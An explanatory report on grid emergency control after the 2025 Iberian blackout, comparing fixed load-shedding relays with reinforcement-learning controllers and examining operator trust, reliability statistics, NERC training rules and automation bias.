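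- **Voltage control at solar and wind plants.** Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even while the voltage was rising.
- **Overvoltage protection.** Some plants had set their protection to trip at voltages that the rules required them to withstand. Others disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.
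- **Load shedding.** The relays worked as designed and could not stop the collapse, because engineers had designed them for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.
- **The link to France.** It went on exporting power from a peninsula that was now short of it, because operators had switched it to constant power half an hour earlier to calm the oscillations.

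The Granada trip shows why it is hard to decide whether a relay tripped incorrectly. The transformer disconnected when its transmission side was at 417.9 kilovolts, although Spanish plants had to stay connected up to at least 435. But the voltage may have been higher on the plant's side, and the panel found that some of these plant-side networks had poorly designed voltage control. At Badajoz, the last reading before the trip was 434 kilovolts, almost at the limit. Spain sometimes allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with the usual European maximum of 420, which left almost no margin between a permitted voltage and one at which plants could disconnect.

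Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had worked correctly and could not make up for generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required. The panel agrees that several conventional generators fell short, but it also lists the manual operation of the reactors among the causes and recommends automating them. Both points can be true, since each reactor may have worked correctly when an operator switched it, even though much of the reactors' capacity was still unused when the voltage rose out of control.

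A larger H in the formula slows the fall in frequency, but more inertia would not have prevented the 2025 blackout. The panel's simulations show that the peninsula would still have lost synchronism with Europe. By contrast, Iberia separated from the rest of Europe for about an hour on 24 July 2021, and ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* records that some customers lost power but the system suffered no major damage. The problem in 2021 was mainly a sudden loss of imports, the kind of emergency load shedding is meant for.

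### Why operators accept relays

Relays can disconnect hundreds of thousands of customers without an operator's approval, yet operators seldom object to them. Researchers have rarely asked operators about relays directly, so any explanation has to rest mainly on how the schemes work.

A relay is simple enough to predict. An operator who sees 59.35 hertz knows what will happen at 59.3 and can try to prevent it, as ERCOT's operators did. The relay also acts only where people are too slow, so it doesn't interfere with their judgement.

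Grid companies also decide in advance which customers to disconnect, so nobody has to choose which neighbourhood goes first during an emergency. In Texas, ERCOT sets the frequencies at which relays disconnect customers and the percentages to disconnect. The local companies choose the circuits and spread them across the region, but they cannot reduce the total without ERCOT's approval. Each company is responsible for having enough customers on its relays, and ERCOT checks this before each summer.

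Technicians can also easily test relays without waiting for an emergency. They can feed a relay an artificial 59.3-hertz signal, much like the one it would receive in a real emergency, and watch it operate. No comparable test exists for software that has to base its decisions on the state of a whole grid, which is one reason operators may be warier of learned emergency controllers.

The Iberian blackout showed that a relay can pass its test and still have the wrong setting, because the test only checks that the relay operates at that setting. Many Spanish plants had settings that differed from the rules or did not suit the grid, and nobody corrected them before the plants disconnected together. Between 11:04 and 11:09 on the morning of the blackout, the voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts in places, and railway transformers at two substations near Zaragoza disconnected although the transmission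 voltage was within limits. Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformers' owner had not adjusted them quickly enough, and calls the event a possible prelude to the blackout. The panel now wants grid companies to investigate such everyday disconnections routinely.

Other grids have had similar trouble. In the 2003 North American blackout, some relays responded to heavily loaded lines as if they had short circuits and disconnected them. After an outage on 9 August 2019, Great Britain introduced five-yearly compliance checks on whether generators can stay connected through a disturbance, according to NESO's *Future-Proofing GB's Power System*. NESO adds that small generators on distribution networks remain a concern.

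Fixed settings can also become outdated even when the relay works correctly. If customers on a circuit use 6 megawatts at noon and generate 8 megawatts of solar power, the circuit supplies 2 megawatts to the grid, and a relay that disconnects it makes the shortage worse. Hardly any circuits supplied power to the grid when engineers first designed these schemes. The panel recommends relays that check the direction of power flow before disconnecting a circuit.

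Its advice to automate the shunt reactors would put a task that operators now do by hand under fixed-rule control. Operators who accept load-shedding relays have little reason to object, but the switch's delay would have to be chosen carefully. During the oscillations, the voltage rose and fell every 1.6 to 5 seconds, and a switch that reacted instantly might have connected and disconnected a reactor with each swing. A delay of six or seven seconds would be longer than a single swing and still let the switch act within the 19 seconds between the first two trips.

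## Learned emergency controllers and the operators who would have to trust them

Operators accept relays partly because they know in advance what a relay will do. But a relay does the same thing whatever else is happening on the grid. Since about 2019, researchers have been developing controllers trained on simulated emergencies to decide when and where to shed load, and how much. In simulation, these controllers usually shed less load than fixed rules do, but they are harder to predict. There seems to be no public record of one shedding load in a real emergency.

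### How a controller learns to shed load

In reinforcement learning, a controller, or "agent", learns by trial and error. It receives measurements and chooses an action, a simulator works out what the grid does next, and a formula called the reward scores the result. Training gradually changes the agent, usually a neural network, to increase its total reward. The agent practises in simulation because a grid company can't cause thousands of real short circuits.

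Much of this research concerns the moments just after a short circuit. Relays isolate the fault within a fraction of a second, but motors that slowed down during the fault draw extra current and can hold the voltage down for many seconds. Disconnecting some load helps the voltage recover. A common standard requires voltage to return to at least 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds after the fault ends, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds.

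*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021) gives a small example of a learned controller, on a test grid of 39 nodes. The controller receives the voltage at four nodes and the share of load still connected at three of them, and it returns the amount of load to shed at each of those three. In one test, relays that shed load at low voltage did not restore the voltage at one node, but the learned controller met the standard.

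In simplified form, the reward at each moment is:

reward = −a × (voltage shortfall) − b × (load shed)

The developers choose the weights a and b, and add a large penalty if the voltage never recovers. Suppose that penalty is 1,000 points and each megawatt of load shed subtracts 1 point. Shedding nothing scores −1,000. Shedding 80 megawatts might score −100, with 20 of those points for a brief dip in voltage, and shedding 200 megawatts might score −205. Training would favour shedding 80 megawatts. But if each megawatt subtracted 15 points, shedding 80 would score −1,220, and the agent would learn to shed nothing and let the voltage collapse. Operators would therefore have to trust the weights as well as the neural network.

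*Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) outlines a training method that works roughly like this:

1. Start with a network that has random settings.
2. Make many copies and change each one slightly at random.
3. Run every copy through simulated faults and add up its rewards.
4. Move the original network's settings towards the changes that scored best.
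5. Repeat until the score stops improving.

The copies can run on separate processors, so the method suits a supercomputer.

### HADREC in simulation

The HADREC project (High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control) applied this method to large grids. PNNL ran the project from August 2019 to November 2022 with Google Research, the software company V&R Energy, and PacifiCorp, a large grid company in the western United States.

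Huang (2023) explains in *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* why the team chose a learned controller. An emergency controller for a large grid must find its answer in under five seconds. Fixed rules are fast enough but don't adapt to conditions. Model-predictive control, which recalculates the best plan as events unfold, took 63.3 seconds on a 300-node test grid. The learned controller took 0.7 seconds because it had done most of its computation during training.

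The most detailed results come from a synthetic model of the Texas grid. The agent received 726 voltages and the demand at 258 substations, and at each step it could shed up to 20% of the load at any of them. It trained for about two days on 14,000 scenarios. The test used 56,000 scenarios, with more fault locations and faults of different lengths. On average, the agent shed 26% less load than rule-based relays, and it earned a higher reward in 99.7% of the scenarios.

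An operator might care more about the other 0.3%, about 170 scenarios in which the learned controller did no better than the rules. Huang does not describe them. They could be near ties or could include a collapse that the rules would have prevented. The training and test scenarios came from the same two months of simulated operation, so the controller was tested on new faults but not on conditions from another season.

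The team then moved to a model of a real grid with 20,000 nodes and to PacifiCorp's data. In one case, the existing protection disconnected eight generators totaling 1,000 megawatts, while HADREC disconnected one 300-megawatt generator. This case appears to be the only basis for the 70% improvement reported in the project's final report, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023). The report also describes HADREC's response as about 20% faster than current industrial practice.

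That 20% is far less than the 60-fold cut in reaction time announced in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Industry Collaboration Powers New Generation of Grid Emergency Control Technology* (2021). The two figures probably have different baselines. The article compares HADREC with operators who respond to alarms, whereas the 20% appears to come from the comparison with automatic protection, which is already fast.

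The same article calls HADREC a decision-support tool, but also says it will automate responses within seconds of a disturbance. An operator could not read, judge and approve a recommendation in time to meet a 1.5-second voltage standard, so HADREC would have to work in closed-loop control for this task. It could advise operators in slower emergencies, where its speed would matter less.

The team released its code publicly in 2022. The final report lists no patent applications or follow-on funding. It describes tests on utility data but no use in a control room. No grid company seems to have announced since then that it uses HADREC.

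### A competition for agents that warn the operator

Operators would find it easier to work with an imperfect controller if it warned them before it failed. "Learning to run a power network", a series of competitions led by RTE, tested this idea in 2021. The competing agents control a simulated grid, mostly by switching lines, rearranging substations and changing generators' output. After the 2020 round, which attracted about 300 contestants, the organisers concluded that the agents still failed in some emergencies that people could probably solve, E&E News reported.

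*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the new rules. Each agent had to run part of a 118-node grid through 24 week-long scenarios while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The agent could warn the operator that one of three areas was in danger. Each warning used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day.

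If the grid failed, a warning counted only if the agent had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes earlier. The ideal was 35 minutes, to give an operator time to study the problem. The published results fit this formula:

score = 100 × (1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) / 25)²) × area factor

The area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its results match the version with the square.) For example, a warning 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area scored 56. Failing without a valid warning scored −200, and avoiding failure scored 100. These scores made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

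About 100 people took part. The table shows how the two best agents did.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid warnings that named the right area | 1 | 0 |
| Warnings per simulated day | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Nine failures had a valid warning, but only one had a warning that sent the operator to the right part of the grid. The winning agent also sent about 80 warnings over the 132 days it ran the grid, and most did not precede a failure. Some of these may have been justified, because the agent may have been in real difficulty and then found a way out, but an operator would still have had to investigate them. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

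In these tests, better controllers were also harder to equip with good warnings. For an agent that did nothing, a simple warning rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios, and a more elaborate rule that simulated the loss of further lines did so in 21. For an agent that took sensible corrective action, the same two rules gave valid warnings in only 10 and 13 scenarios. The active agent's failures were harder to predict because it solved the obvious problems, such as overloads, that made the passive agent fail.

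No real operators took part in the competition. The attention budget is a reasonable way to discourage constant alarms, but it doesn't show whether a person would believe the fourth warning of the week after three false ones. A warning 35 minutes ahead also requires an overload that develops slowly. It would not have been possible in the last half-minute of the Iberian blackout.

Progress since then has been uneven. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built with grid companies in France, Britain and Germany, reports that existing learning methods struggle with the uncertainty, long time horizons and physical limits of real grids. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of work since the first competition, found that agents still struggled when an opponent attacked lines. It also describes a large gap between the competitions' test grids and real ones. In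 the related 2026 competition, one of the five top-ranked entries used no learned decision rule.

### Learned controllers on live grids

The best-known attempt to put a learned controller into a control room comes from China. It began as Grid Mind, a voltage controller tested on a 14-node grid in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019). In November 2019, the developers installed a successor in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations and five power plants on its high-voltage network.

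Every five minutes, the agent read the state of the grid and calculated new voltage settings for the plants' 12 generators. It had to keep voltages within limits and reduce the energy lost in the lines. Over six weeks, it processed 7,249 snapshots. In 1,019 of them, a voltage was outside its limits, and the agent's settings fully corrected 1,014 and improved the other five. Losses fell by 3.6% on average.

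These results seem to come from power-flow calculations on real snapshots, which show what would have happened if the generators had adopted the settings. Diao and colleagues don't clearly state that any generator did. Six weeks contain about 12,100 five-minute intervals, so about 40% have no snapshot in the results. If the calculation could not solve the missing cases, they may include some of the most difficult moments. In 2020, a closed-loop pilot was "underway" in a small zone, where the agent was to switch capacitors and reactors, but its results are hard to find.

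A later paper, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), describes the same approach in the control centre of an unnamed province in East China. The developers report that a power-flow program checks each proposed action before anyone carries it out. They tested the agent on top of the province's existing automatic voltage control, and report that it fixed all voltage violations in the test data. They emphasise the "live operational environment", but it is again unclear how many actions reached real equipment.

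A pilot in Xinchang County, Zhejiang, provides clearer evidence of a learned controller acting on a live grid. On 12 June 2026, solar output rose so much that power began to flow backwards through the local network. A reinforcement-learning agent issued commands to stop hydropower units and reconfigured five distribution lines, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The short report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, doesn't state whether an operator approved the commands or how often the agent makes mistakes.

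A learned controller has apparently acted on a live grid, but in a local network and without disconnecting customers. The Jiangsu agent also had an easier task than HADREC because it could correct a poor voltage setting five minutes later. An emergency controller has only seconds to act, and a mistake may black out a city.

### What the industry wants from AI in emergencies

The most useful figures on attitudes come from *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey of about 110 experts. Of the respondents, 52% worked for grid companies and other utilities, 22% for vendors and 26% for universities. They rated possible uses of machine learning, and the table gives some of the results in percent.

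| Use | Already in use | Medium or high priority | Low priority or not relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting demand and local generation | 48 | 48 | 4 |
| Risk assessment | 9 | 65 | 26 |
| Grid monitoring | 8 | 65 | 27 |
| Operations processes | 6 | 60 | 34 |
| Unplanned emergencies | 5 | 60 | 35 |

The figures in the last row are almost the same as those for ordinary operations processes other than forecasting, so they aren't good evidence that people want AI in emergencies but don't trust it enough to use it. Forecasting probably differs because the software is already on the market and a bad forecast is easy to detect the next day. Respondents also had practical problems unrelated to emergencies, such as poor or badly linked data, which 65% named as a barrier.

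The survey is also limited evidence about operators. All the respondents used or developed machine learning for grid operation, so they were probably more favourable to it than average. Cremer and colleagues don't report how many worked shifts in a control room. The 5% is only five or six people. "Unplanned emergency" could cover anything from predicting storm damage to shedding load.

In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) draw on decades of experience in and around control rooms. They describe control-room staff as "traditionally hesitant" about new tools, but think staff accept a tool if it addresses a real problem, is accurate, resolves the problem without ambiguity, presents a clear message, is available around the clock and lets people take over when it malfunctions. A controller that acts within a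 second can't easily meet the last condition, because an operator could switch it off before or after an emergency but hardly during one.

Jeremy Renshaw, then AI director at EPRI, told E&E News in 2021 that widespread adoption of AI in grid operation would take 5 to 15 years. He thought even five years was "very optimistic" for split-second emergency decisions. Five years later, his caution looks justified. The Nordic operators in the 2026 questionnaire study also had doubts about reliability.

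### Five objections and what developers reply

The most serious technical objection is that an emergency may be unlike anything in the training data. A controller trained on low voltage after short circuits has learned nothing useful about an event like the Iberian blackout, in which the voltage rose too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020) acknowledges that learned control usually can't guarantee safety, and proposes a training method that takes the voltage limits into account. On a 39-node grid, the resulting controller also coped with faults it had not seen in training.

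HADREC's developers offered two further responses. The first, described in *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, is a controller that learns a short numerical description of current conditions and can adapt to new ones. Adapting took 5.3 minutes on the 300-node grid, which is fast enough to prepare for the evening peak but too slow to respond once a fault has begun. The second is a hybrid system that can switch from the learned controller to fixed rules. This is more reassuring, provided the system can detect conditions it can't handle. The competition showed how difficult that can be, although HADREC's task is different.

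*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), a study with the grid company ISO New England, tested learned voltage control on the company's own detailed grid model. It identified performance bottlenecks and concluded that AI methods needed further development. Its main concerns included the accuracy of the model and changes in the grid's layout. Better learning algorithms may help with layout changes, but they cannot correct an inaccurate model by themselves.

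Operators also object that they would have no time to check the decision. Some developers avoid this problem by giving the agent less urgent tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), the agent suggests remedial actions for overloaded lines, and operators keep their procedures and the final decision. Others have software check the decision, as in East China. But a power-flow program calculates only the steady state after an action, so it can't show whether the voltage will recover in time. For the fastest emergencies, engineers would have to approve the controller in advance, as they do with relays, though a relay is easier to approve because its rule fits on one line.

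A related complaint is that a neural network's decisions come without explanations. Huang lists explainable reinforcement learning as future work, and Marot and colleagues mention a method that summarises a controller's actions in a series of plots. Another option is to restrict the controller, as HADREC's team did in one version by filtering its actions against performance requirements. The filter made the controller more robust in tests. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, want interfaces that let people validate an AI's results and stay involved. None of this would help an operator during the event. Explanations could help a great deal beforehand, when engineers decide whether to install the controller, and afterwards, when investigators ask why a district lost power.

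Developers have said least about blame. Their usual reply is that operators will remain in charge, and Marot and colleagues expect no purely autonomous agents "any time soon". Keeping operators in charge answers the objection only if they can refuse an action in practice. Otherwise it makes the problem worse, because the operator would have to answer for an action taken before anyone could read the alarm.

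The last objection is that a machine would decide whose power to cut. Developers reply that it would cut less. PNNL's forerunner to HADREC reduced the number of affected customers by 20 to 65% in initial studies, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2019). This is a strong argument if the results hold on a real grid, since every alternative also disconnects people. But it also matters who loses power. A relay scheme spreads the cuts according to a plan that people can inspect, whereas a learned controller would shed load wherever that helped most, so districts near a weak part of the grid might lose power repeatedly. The reward in the simplified formula also gives a megawatt at a hospital the same weight as any other, unless the developers exclude it or give it more weight.

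Grid companies could also arrange to disconnect willing customers first. The Jiangsu Development and Reform Commission's *省发展改革委关于开展负荷快速响应能力建设工作的通知*, a draft notice on fast-responding demand, would enrol batteries, air conditioning, vehicle chargers and large factories for rapid cuts in an emergency. The notice doesn't mention learned controllers, but a learned controller that could disconnect only these customers would meet much of the objection. In a severe emergency, the controller might run out of load to shed, and relays would then have to disconnect other customers as they do now.

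### Why ten successes prove so little

Operators want to see equipment work before they rely on it, as they did with remote-controlled switches in the 1990s. For emergency controllers, this standard runs into a statistical problem. If a controller fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

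p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Decisions without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 35,040 (every quarter-hour for a year) | 0.009% |

A controller that fails in 26% of emergencies would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten without a failure. Ten straight successes therefore put an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, though the actual rate may be much lower. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 straight successes, or 299 years at one emergency a year. Software that balances supply and demand every quarter-hour could reach that number in just over three days.

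The calculation assumes that decisions are independent, that the chance of failure stays the same, and that someone would notice every failure. These assumptions make the balancing software look more reliable than the evidence supports. Neighbouring quarter-hours share weather and forecasting errors, so a year contains far fewer than 35,040 independent tests. If each day counts as one test, the limit for a year rises from 0.009% to 0.8%.

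Updates also make the failure rate harder to estimate. The developers in Jiangsu retrained their agent twice a week, so each version made only about 1,000 decisions before it was replaced. A thousand decisions without a failure would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. Results from earlier versions are useful evidence only to the extent that the new version behaves like them.

By the same arithmetic, an operator who has handled ten emergencies well has not proved a failure rate below 26% either, and few operators have handled that many. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some critical tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in a career. Operators therefore can't fairly demand a long record of real emergencies from the machine when their colleagues lack one too. They can reasonably reply that they have other evidence about a colleague, because they know how that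 person was trained and reasons. A colleague can also telephone someone when a reading looks wrong.

Simulation can supply at least some of the missing numbers. If a controller handled 56,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.005%. Engineers can also use simulation to test the controller and the relays on exactly the same fault, which is impossible on a real grid, and to search for cases in which the controller fails. The best argument against operators who would reject such a controller outright is that keeping the existing relays also carries a risk if the controller beats them in nearly every simulated fault.

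But the 0.005% applies only to emergencies like the simulated ones, on a grid that behaves like the model. A more honest limit is:

real failure rate ≤ failure rate in simulation + share of emergencies that the simulation gets wrong

If engineers think the grid model would be seriously wrong in one emergency out of 50, simulations can't establish a failure rate for the controller below about 2%, and running another million would hardly change that limit. In Spain, for example, some solar and wind plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood. A model that used the official settings would have wrongly kept those plants connected in every run.

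The best way to find such errors is to check the model against real disturbances. A grid company could run the controller on live measurements without letting it act, as the Nordic companies did with their balancing algorithm. Ordinary short circuits are much more common than emergencies, and after each one engineers could compare the voltages in the model with those on the grid. They could also count how often the controller would have shed load needlessly. A year of this would give operators solid evidence about needless disconnections, but much less about whether the controller would save the grid in an emergency, because there might not be one that year.

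## Operator training in North America and the 2024 advice on AI

Operators trust a colleague in an emergency partly because they know what training that person has had. In North America, much of that training follows rules from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). These rules became stricter after the 2003 blackout, in which a control room's alarm software failed and the operators didn't notice. The rules give grid companies a workable framework for emergency training. However, the main training standard doesn't mention AI, and some of its gaps matter more as software takes over routine decisions.

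### The alarms that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, failed, and its operators received no new alarms after 14:14. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the failure, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). Without alarms, they didn't know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, and they took no action that might have contained the problem. The blackout that followed cut power to 50 million people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

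NERC held the operators partly responsible for not recognising that their alarm software had failed. The operators also didn't warn neighbouring control rooms, although no procedure specifically required them to. The criticism is fair but a little harsh, because an alarm screen looks much the same when the software has crashed as when the grid is calm, so the operators would have had to notice that the usual alarms were missing. AI assistants create the same difficulty, since one that has stopped working can look like one that has nothing to recommend.

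The joint American and Canadian investigation concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Its final report made 46 recommendations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. In its covering letter, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) made it the first priority to turn the voluntary reliability rules into mandatory ones, with substantial penalties for companies that broke them. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reported that the investigators also wanted better training and certification for operators.

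The training rules took another decade to reach their present form. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) gives the history. In 2007 FERC approved 83 of NERC's standards, including four on staffing and training. It also told NERC to fit training to each job and to make larger companies use simulators. NERC's board adopted a new training standard, *Standard PER-005-1* (2009), and FERC approved it the following year. Its requirements included at least 32 hours of emergency training per operator every 12 months.

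The replacement, PER-005-2, was approved in 2014 and took effect in 2016. It covers more staff, including those in local transmission control centres, but sets no minimum number of training hours. NERC argued that a fixed minimum ignored the differences between companies and the risks they pose to the grid. That is reasonable, but a minimum also protects training time when a control room is short of staff. A company can now cut emergency training without breaking a numerical limit.

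### Task lists, examinations and continuing education

PER-005-2 regulates the training that companies give. NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* sets out a cycle that works roughly like this:

1. The company lists the real-time tasks its operators perform that affect reliability. It reviews the list every calendar year.
2. It designs training for those tasks and delivers it.
3. It verifies that each operator can perform each assigned task. If it adds or changes a task, it must verify this again within six months.
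4. It evaluates the whole programme every calendar year and makes the changes that the evaluation shows it needs.

According to the application notes, companies should define success in terms an instructor can measure or observe. In one example, an operator facing an overload has to use the correct procedure to bring loading back within normal limits.

Some companies must also give emergency training with a simulator or similar technology. This rule applies only to companies that control equipment whose overload could endanger a whole interconnected grid, or that have protection systems or operating guides for such overloads.

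The third step has a weakness that matters for automation, because a company has to verify each operator's ability only "at least once" unless the task changes. An operator who showed in 2017 that they could balance the grid by hand may never have to show it again, even if software has done the job since 2025. A company might also remove the manual task from its list because operators no longer perform it, and then stop teaching it. The six-month limit also allows operators to use a new tool for that long before anyone verifies that they use it properly.

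PJM objected to the standard for a different reason. It told FERC that the rules put too much emphasis on individual training records and other paperwork, and that accrediting whole training programmes would work better. FERC replied that companies could use accreditation if they also met the standard.

Operators also need a personal certificate. In a 2023 article on training simulators, Bose, Podmore and Spanel list four kinds: one for reliability coordinators, one for transmission, one for balancing and interchange (trade with neighbouring areas), and one that combines the last two. Candidates take an exam, and holders keep their certificate by completing continuing-education hours. Each certificate requires 30 hours of simulation. In Europe, by contrast, each transmission company certifies its own operators.

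A NERC certificate lasts three years, so 30 hours is about ten a year. That is less than a third of the old 32-hour minimum for emergency training, although the two requirements don't cover exactly the same things. Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency without a simulator, also count towards the 30 hours. Bose and colleagues call the simulation requirements in general "not very specific".

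Operators still renewed their certificates through continuing education in October 2025, when Hoke and Curley (2025) described a new online system to PJM's training subcommittee. Operators would use it to register for examinations, renew certificates and track their hours, and training providers would use it to submit courses. The launch was then planned for October 2026.

### What a simulator can rehearse

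Before simulators, operators learned from older colleagues and could take years to experience enough emergencies to become confident. The first simulator for grid operators appeared in 1977, shortly before a blackout in New York City that prompted Consolidated Edison, the city's utility, to install one. For a long time, simulators could model fewer than 100 nodes in real time, so trainees practised general procedures on an imaginary grid. By 2000, simulators could model thousands of nodes and replay real emergencies.

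A modern simulator has three parts. A model of the grid calculates what the equipment does, usually second by second, which is fast enough because real screens refresh only every few seconds. A copy of the control room's software shows the results and accepts the trainee's commands. The third part is a separate station where the instructor causes failures, plays the people on the phone with the trainee, and can pause, rewind and replay the session.

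PJM has trained 120 people at once, in 30 parallel sessions on an invented grid called Cascadia. Companies from five south-western states put more than 250 people through a joint exercise over five weeks. Bose and colleagues find restoration exercises the simplest to build for large groups, because everyone starts with a blackout. Emergency exercises are harder to design, since a disturbance usually leaves much of the grid unaffected and some trainees with nothing to do. Instructors therefore often choose storms, fires or gas shortages that affect a wide area.

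The replica control room should include all the software that operators use. This includes any AI assistant, which should be connected to the simulated grid so that it reacts to simulated trouble. Operators who use the assistant on every ordinary shift but train for emergencies without it get no practice in deciding when to ignore it.

### How checking turns into pressing a button

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations says the operator should make the final decision. This advice doesn't bind grid companies. The paper also acknowledges that operators who start by checking the software's answers may end up approving them without checking.

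A hypothetical example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an assistant makes 40 recommendations per shift, one in 200 is wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. A careful operator spends two hours of every shift on checks and finds an error about once in five shifts, or once in ten hours of checking. An operator who approves everything saves those two hours, and on most shifts all the advice is correct. Even a bad recommendation may do no visible harm, because the line failure it didn't account for probably won't happen that day. The operator therefore gets hardly any feedback that would correct the habit.

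The more accurate an AI assistant is, the harder it is for operators to keep checking its recommendations. If only one recommendation in 2,000 is wrong, finding an error takes 100 hours of checking. A reasonable operator might decide, perhaps correctly, that the time is better spent watching the weather. So it makes little sense for a company to tell operators to check everything. It could instead name the recommendations that always need a check, such as those that disconnect customers or depend on data known to be unreliable, and leave operators enough time to check them.

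Operator approval did not stop the extremely expensive battery instructions in Great Britain in December 2023. A company that relies on operators to make the final decision should therefore measure how often they catch bad advice.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why such problems are hard to avoid. Her paper *Ironies of Automation*, which deals mainly with industrial process control, begins with a designer who regards people as unreliable and automates as much as possible. People are left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

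Monitoring is difficult because people can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on the screen. They also can't properly check a computer that decides faster or uses more information than they do. They can only judge whether its answer looks acceptable.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of the current situation. An operator who has been watching the machine may need time to work out what has changed and what is likely to happen next, which an operator who had been in control for an hour would already know. In an emergency, there may not be time for this. The failures that the machine can't handle are likely to be unusual, so the operator who takes over needs more skill than before.

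Operators of the most reliable automatic systems get the least practice, so those systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. But a simulator can't be programmed with faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies as well as fixed responses. She thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. The same criticism applies to NERC's task lists, since a company can only list tasks it has foreseen.

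Her argument doesn't prove that automation makes a system less safe. Suppose operators without automation face ten dangerous situations a year and handle 95% of them, so they fail about once every two years. Automation then handles nine of the ten. If the operators, now out of practice, handle the remaining one 70% of the time, they fail about once every three years, which is an improvement. If they handle it less than 50% of the time, they fail more often than before. Whether automation helps depends on how far their skill declines, which has to be established from evidence.

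### Evidence on automation bias and lost skill

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures automation bias or skill loss in working grid operators, so the best evidence comes from other settings. The American and Dutch trials of advisory tools came closest to such an experiment, but the participant in the ACAT trial distrusted the tool from early on, and TenneT's operators never received bad advice during their test.

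Most recent control-room experiments test whether AI helps when it works. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 participants handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with or without an AI that recommended procedures and settings. They collected data from questionnaires, eye tracking, smartwatches and computer logs. People with the AI reported a lower workload and had better situational awareness. Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators. A support system cut the students' errors and decision time by 25% each.

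These results weaken the case for keeping AI away from operators, but neither experiment tested whether people lose skills by using it. Abbas and colleagues would go further and have the software step in when it detects that a person is overloaded or likely to fail. This could prevent accidents, but it would also take away practice in the most difficult situations, which operators have few other chances to get.

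*Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) reports the experiment most relevant to training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 people to manage faults in a simulated process-control system, with an automatic aid that diagnosed each fault. Participants who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards than those who had only been told it could make them. People who checked less were also more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. With only 24 participants, however, the experiment gives little evidence about how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent or how long its effect lasts.

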